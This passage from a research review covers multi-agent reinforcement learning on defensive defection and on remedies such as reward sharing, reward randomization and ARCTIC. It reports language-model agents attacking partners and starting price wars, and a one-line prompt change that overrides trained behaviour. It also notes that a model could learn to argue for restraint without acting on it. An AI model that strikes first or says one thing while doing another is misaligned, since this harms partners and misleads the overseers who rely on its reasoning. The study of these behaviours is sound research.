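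One result does look like mutual distrust. In two of nine runs, copies of an agent trained against the cheater undercut each other into a price war, although neither faced a cheater any longer. But undercutting also wins customers, so greed could explain the price war as well as fear could.

### Attacks that a model rarely tries

Matching the cheater's price cuts didn't stop the cheating. The agent could have stopped it for ten periods by starting a price war, a much deeper cut that cost it 27% of one period's competitive profit. Over a whole game, starting price wars would have earned the agent 5% more than the next best response, but none of the nine runs learned to do it. Each run tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating, so GRPO had very little to reinforce. Against rivals that cheated more often, the advantage of a price war rose to between 9% and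 19%, but no language model learned to start one unaided.

Q-learners, which try every price at random, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience as the language models. With the same amount of experience, they learned it in only one run of 50. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the language model's answers with a price war and updated the model as if it had chosen that answer itself, it learned to wage a price war in all four runs. In three of them, it did so mostly in situations like those where they had forced one.

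A harm penalty may have the same limitation, since training can only reinforce attacks that the model sometimes tries. GPT-4o attacked its partner in five of six trials without food, so training would have plenty of attacks to reinforce from the start. Models that never attacked in those trials might almost never attack during training either, and even a very large penalty might then teach them only to withdraw. Gridworld agents begin by firing at random, so they may be a poor guide to how readily a particular language model would learn to strike first.

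Tran and Yu didn't vary a penalty for being undercut, but their game would suit such a test. Researchers could add an extra loss each time the rival undercuts the agent, then count how often the agent undercuts a new rival that never cheats.

A prompt can override what an agent learned in training. The researchers added one line to the prompt, "Reference price: 1.34", a price low enough to count as a price war. Of the 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B that they tested, 16 opened at exactly that price in at least 97% of games, before they had seen any price from the rival. None of them did so without the line. After opening at that price, 12 kept to it for at least 90% of the game. A trained agent that never struck first in testing could therefore still do so after a small change to the prompt.

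## Training changes that reduce defensive defection

Defensive defection means attacking or abandoning a partner to avoid becoming its victim. If agents defect because the possible loss is large, training changes that offset the loss or make partners more reliable should restore cooperation. Researchers have tried several such changes, mostly in stag hunts, where the defensive choice is to abandon the partner rather than attack it.

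### Sharing the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents on a mixture of two rewards:

U = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 0.5 gives both rewards equal weight. In the notation used so far, their threshold formula becomes

q* = [(R − T) + α(T − S)] / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

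The table applies it to the stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1.

| S | q*, selfish agent | q*, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Hunts stag at any q |
| −5 | 14% | 71% |
| −20 | 4.5% | 57% |
| −100 | 1.0% | 51% |

As the penalty grows, q* approaches α. An agent that weighs both rewards equally should therefore keep hunting stag with any partner that is more likely than not to do the same, however severe the penalty. The agent still loses by hunting stag alone, but it also counts what its partner loses if the agent hunts hare and leaves the partner to hunt stag alone.

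In their experiment, R was 2, T and P were both 1, and S varied. Both S and the agents' prosociality affected how often policy-gradient learners reached mutual stag, and making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. One prosocial agent may not be enough when penalties are severe. If both agents start out equally likely to choose stag or hare and learn in very small steps, one prosocial agent is enough only if S is above −1, while two should succeed at any S.

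One agent also has less influence in a larger group. In a five-agent network, one prosocial agent at the centre of a star greatly improved the group's chances of coordinating, but one prosocial agent made little difference when every agent played with every other. In another game, five players each chose how much effort to contribute, and the lowest contribution determined everyone's return. Coordination stayed poor in that game even when all five players were prosocial.

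Making only one agent prosocial also helped little on a grid where a stag chases the nearest agent. During early exploration, the agent being chased usually met the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid it. If both were prosocial, each had a reason to join the hunt and spare its partner the loss from meeting the stag alone.

Reward sharing can't show whether fear or greed caused the defection, because it weakens both motives equally. It lowers T and raises S by the same amount, α(T − S).

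### Training on altered rewards first

Tang and colleagues, who found in their penalty sweep that mutual stag becomes rarer as S falls, proposed a remedy called reward randomization. They draw a set of random reward functions for the same game and train a separate pair of agents on each. They then score every pair under the original rewards, pick the best pair and continue training it under those rewards.

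For a stag hunt with payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, N draws provably produce at least one pair of agents that hunts stag with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N. With ten draws, that probability is over 99%. The original penalty doesn't appear in the formula because the agents don't face it until after they have learned to cooperate.

Their grid game Monster-Hunt has the same scoring as Slumbers and colleagues' grid stag hunt, with a monster in place of the stag and apples in place of plants. Agents trained with reward randomization scored higher than agents trained with six other methods, including ordinary training with shared rewards. The most successful altered games gave no points for apples and rewarded an agent with 2 or 5 points for meeting the monster alone, instead of penalizing it. When training continued under the original rewards, the agents always learned the best strategy,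 in which they meet first and then approach the monster together.

This suggests that the penalty mainly stops agents from discovering cooperation and does less to end it afterwards. A designer could therefore introduce a harm penalty only once agents cooperate reliably. However, the altered games also removed the reward for apples, which may have mattered as much as removing the penalty. A penalty of 2 is also mild, and a penalty of 100 could still end cooperation if agents kept exploring.

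In Agar.io, Tang and colleagues varied the bonus for eating the other agent and how much the two agents shared rewards, but they didn't change the penalty for lost mass. In the version with a penalty, ordinary training typically went through three stages. First, the agents learned to hunt and sometimes cooperated. Then one happened to eat the other and gained a large bonus, which made the policy aggressive. Finally, the agents kept apart and hunted alone, a change the penalty may have contributed to.

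| Version and training | Attacks per episode | Joint hunts per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for lost mass, ordinary training | 0.29 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| Penalty, fully shared rewards | 0.53 | 2.20 | 3.8 |
| Penalty, reward randomization | 0.55 | 2.03 | 4.3 |
| No penalty, ordinary training | 0.41 | 0.03 | 3.6 |
| No penalty, fully shared rewards | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.6 |
| No penalty, no bonus for eating the partner | 0.52 | 1.60 | 6.0 |
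| No penalty, reward randomization | 0.90 | 2.04 | 8.9 |

Attacks became more common as rewards improved, because some agents were feeding each other. In one strategy, the smaller agent waited in a corner for its partner to eat it. In another, the two took turns giving up part of their mass. Counting only attacks would therefore make the highest-earning agents look the most aggressive.

In the version without a penalty, removing the bonus for eating the partner in training raised joint hunts from almost none to 1.6 per episode. Fully shared rewards had no such effect. Greed therefore seems to have been a major reason the agents did not cooperate in that version.

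### Discounting bad surprises

Another approach keeps the rewards the same but changes how agents learn from them. Hysteretic Q-learning uses two learning rates, a normal one when a result is better than expected and a lower one when it is worse. Lenient learning ignores many of an action's low rewards early in training and fewer as the agent gains experience with that action. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe lenient learning as a form of optimism.

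In the earlier example of censored feedback, an agent that took a 200-point hit went a long time without holding back at a learning rate of 0.1, but only a short time at 0.01. An agent that used 0.01 for outcomes worse than expected and 0.1 for outcomes better than expected would resume holding back after one harmless encounter.

This protection makes the agent's estimates inaccurate. With those two rates, it eventually values holding back as if the odds of an attack were a tenth of their true value. If L = 20, striking is the better choice against any partner that attacks more than 8.7% of the time, but the hysteretic agent holds back until the rate reaches about 49%. Against a partner that attacks 40% of the time, it would lose an average of 6.2 points per encounter when it could have earned 1 by striking. Lenient learning should have less of this problem in the long run because its leniency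 fades.

Both methods come mainly from work on teams that share a single reward, where a bad result usually means poor coordination rather than hostility. Liu and Fang's optimistic agents are more relevant here because each had its own reward, and they learned to hunt stag despite a 10-point loss for hunting alone. Ganguly and colleagues' damping works differently because it shrinks both good and bad updates.

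### Penalising attacks on cooperative partners

Designers can also penalise the attacker. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defined several rewards based on moral theories and used them to train Q-learners in repeated games. The most relevant reward takes 5 points from an agent that defects against an opponent that cooperated in the previous round. Others give an agent points for cooperating with anyone, for equal payoffs, or for the total both players earn.

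The 5-point fine replaces the game's own payoffs, so an agent trained on it loses nothing when its partner defects. The change therefore both removes the penalty for being harmed and adds a fine for harming others, and any increase in cooperation could come from either. The rule also depends on the partner's last move, so it doesn't apply to a new partner that hasn't moved yet.

Adding the fine to the game's payoffs would better test whether it can offset a harm penalty. In their stag hunt, R − T and P − S are both 1, so q* is 50%. A 5-point fine for defecting against a partner that is holding back would raise q* to 86%. Adding a harm penalty of 20 would then lower it to 22%, and a penalty of 100 would lower it to 5.6%. The fine has to grow with the harm penalty to keep q* from falling.

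Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi have since applied game and moral rewards to language models. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) builds on that work by replacing the penalty for actions with a score for moral reasoning. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 4, partly on whether the reasoning supports the action, and this score is added to the game's payoff. The paper acknowledges that nobody has validated these grades against human moral judgments. Using this kind of training to reduce first strikes would also require checking behaviour, because a model could learn to write convincingly about restraint without becoming less likely to attack.

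In his thesis on Hobbes, Long has agents play the Civilization Game, a model of life without government. The agents consider how their actions affect what others learn, and they can establish by majority vote a sovereign that changes everyone's rewards. Long reports that they learned to cooperate. A sovereign that punishes attackers makes retaliation more certain, which by the threshold formula should discourage first strikes. But considering others' learning could also explain the cooperation, since an agent that sees its defections teaching others to defect has a reason to stop. The result doesn't show which of these mechanisms was necessary.

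### Changing the penalty, the exits or the partners

The simplest remedy is a smaller harm penalty. The next table shows the strike threshold for each design, using the earlier example in which striking a harmless partner loses 2 points, an early strike prevents half the harm, and harmless partners never hit back.

| Change | q* at L = 20 | q* at L = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Cap the harm penalty at 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
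| Add a fine of L for striking a harmless partner | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Add a fine of L for striking anyone | Never strike | Never strike |

These thresholds follow from payoffs alone. The closest experiments removed a penalty completely, which helped agents cooperate in Escalation but was associated with more attacks in Agar.io. A cap could therefore reduce defensive attacks but increase predatory ones. It would also make agents less careful about dangers unrelated to their partners.

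A fine for striking anyone, equal to the penalty for being harmed, would stop first strikes because a strike can avert at most one such penalty. It would also stop an agent from defending itself against a partner that is certain to attack. Fining only strikes against harmless partners avoids this problem, but the environment then needs a rule for identifying them. The closest test is Köster and colleagues' berry game, which fined agents for hitting unmarked players, but hitting a player in that game did not protect the shooter.

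A retreat that loses agents little reward should help if it is also safe. On the exposed map from the earlier example, an attacker hit 60% of the agents that left. At a penalty of L = 20, adding 0.5 points to the reward for leaving would make it as good as striking, but at L = 200 the addition would have to be 9.5 points. If the attacker hit only 50% of retreating agents, leaving would be better than striking at every penalty. Designers who want agents to withdraw would therefore do better to add cover than to increase the reward for leaving.

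Agents can also avoid danger by choosing their partners. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an agent's past actions affect who chooses it later. Defecting brings an immediate gain but may drive away future partners. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) note in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* that earlier work found partner selection could produce cooperation even among purely selfish agents.

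One study used a similar mechanism with 16 agents, each of which saw every other agent's last move before choosing a partner. Some types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards cooperation. Partner choice only partly protects an agent from known defectors, because it still has to play if one chooses it. Seeing last moves also makes partners less ambiguous, so defection could fall because agents have better information rather than because encounters are safer.

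Training with many harmless partners lowers q instead of raising q*. Suppose an agent's usual partners attack half the time. At L = 20, about two thirds of all its training partners would have to be harmless for holding back to be the better choice, and at L = 200 about 96% would. This assumes the agent learns how many partners are harmless, which it can't do if it always strikes first, because its feedback is censored. The harmless partners would need to be there from the start, or the agent would need to explore enough to discover them.

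*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) varies the mix of partners by using agents that learn at different speeds but remain selfish and short-sighted. This variation can keep the population from ending in constant defection, and random noise in learning can have a similar effect. Payoffs alone therefore don't determine whether selfish learners settle on defection, so a test of harm penalties should keep the spread of learning rates fixed.

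### The risk of being exploited

The main objection to all these remedies is that an agent that trusts more easily is easier to exploit. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that selfish play is better if the partner can't learn to cooperate. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes the same trade-off in earlier work on language models, where ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could make models more vulnerable to self-interested agents.

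*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method called ARCTIC to limit this vulnerability. An ARCTIC agent starts by assuming that its partner is an adversary. Whenever it earns more than it could guarantee itself against any opponent, it adds the surplus to its risk capital, which runs from 0 to 1. With risk capital of 0.3, it plans as if there were a 30% chance that its partner rewards cooperation and a 70% chance that its partner is an adversary. Losses reduce the risk capital, which makes the agent more cautious again.

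Roman and colleagues tested trained agents over 100 rounds of a stag hunt with R = 1, T = 0.75, P = 0.25 and S = 0. An agent that always hunts hare is guaranteed at least 25 points. Each entry is the score of the agent named on the left.

| Agent | With its own kind | With an ordinary learner | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital 0 | 27.0 | 94.3 | 24.9 |
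| ARCTIC, starting capital 1 | 73.4 | 95.2 | 24.6 |

The ordinary learner cooperated almost perfectly with other ordinary learners but lost nearly everything to a defector. ARCTIC avoided that loss, but two ARCTIC agents that started without capital barely did better than two defectors, because each waited for a sign of goodwill that the other was too cautious to give. When they started with full capital, their score rose to 73.4 and they lost only about a quarter of a point against the defector, so much of their caution was unnecessary, at least in this game.

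ARCTIC's caution also lowered its partner's score. The ordinary learner earned 78.6 points when paired with an ARCTIC agent that had no starting capital, about 21 fewer than when paired with another ordinary learner.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained to expect cooperation earned 9.9 points against a defector, while ARCTIC earned 24.8. Two ARCTIC agents playing each other earned 34.1 points each, or 45.4 with full starting capital. Both scores are well below the 75 points that constant cooperation would bring.

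A severe harm penalty makes this kind of trust much slower to build. In the tournament's stag hunt, one round of mutual cooperation earns enough surplus to cover three betrayals. With R = 4, P = 1 and S = −20, an agent needs seven rounds of cooperation to cover one betrayal.

Roman and colleagues also derive how quickly an agent can increase its cooperation without exceeding its risk limit. If c_k is the chance that it cooperates in round k, then at best

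c_k = c_(k−1) + C × c_(k−2)

where C depends on the gain from cooperation relative to the loss from betrayal. Taking C as (R − P)/(P − S), an agent that begins by cooperating 1% of the time needs at least 6 rounds to reach full cooperation in the tournament's game. It needs at least 39 if S = −20 in the stag hunt with R = 4 and P = 1, and at least 162 if S = −100. An agent that meets each partner only briefly would stay defensive throughout.

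The method also requires the agent to know what reward it can guarantee itself and to recognise cooperation, and both are harder in large environments. Roman and colleagues add that the method protects against adversaries but not against a partner that leaves the agent slightly more than its guaranteed minimum and keeps an unfair share of the rest.

### Adapting to the partner

An agent may be able to trust some partners and defend itself against others. Tang and colleagues trained agents with memory against a mixture of policies from reward randomization, without telling them which policy they faced. In Agar.io, the researchers switched the partner halfway through an episode. After a switch from a cooperative to a competitive partner, the adaptive agent scored 0.7 points, almost as much as the 0.8 scored by an agent trained for competitive partners. After the opposite switch, it scored 2.5,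 compared with 3.6 for an agent trained for cooperative partners.

Its results in the ten-round stag hunt are less reassuring. On average, the adaptive agent hunted stag in 9.3 rounds with a partner that always hunted stag, and in 3.6 rounds with a partner that always hunted hare. Tang and colleagues describe this as successful adaptation. At the game's original payoffs, where S = −50, the agent would lose about 174 points with the hare-hunting partner when it could have earned 10. Results varied widely, so the agent probably adapted well in some runs but kept hunting stag in others, even though its partner never did.

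Other methods build the adaptation into the agent's rules. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), an agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running debit for its partner's defections. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent defects for a set number of turns and then cooperates again. This gives the partner a reason to cooperate and keeps one bad episode from ending cooperation permanently.

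However, the agent may not be able to see what its partner did. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes agents designed for this case, which respond only to their own past rewards. These agents cooperate with cooperators and avoid exploitation by constant defectors in a large class of games. The paper also discusses why agents sometimes need to understand the intentions behind an action as well as its consequences.

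Severe harm penalties make that limitation more serious. An agent that judges partners by its own rewards can't distinguish an accidental 200-point hit from a deliberate one. If it is tolerant enough to forgive the accident, it will also forgive the first deliberate attack.
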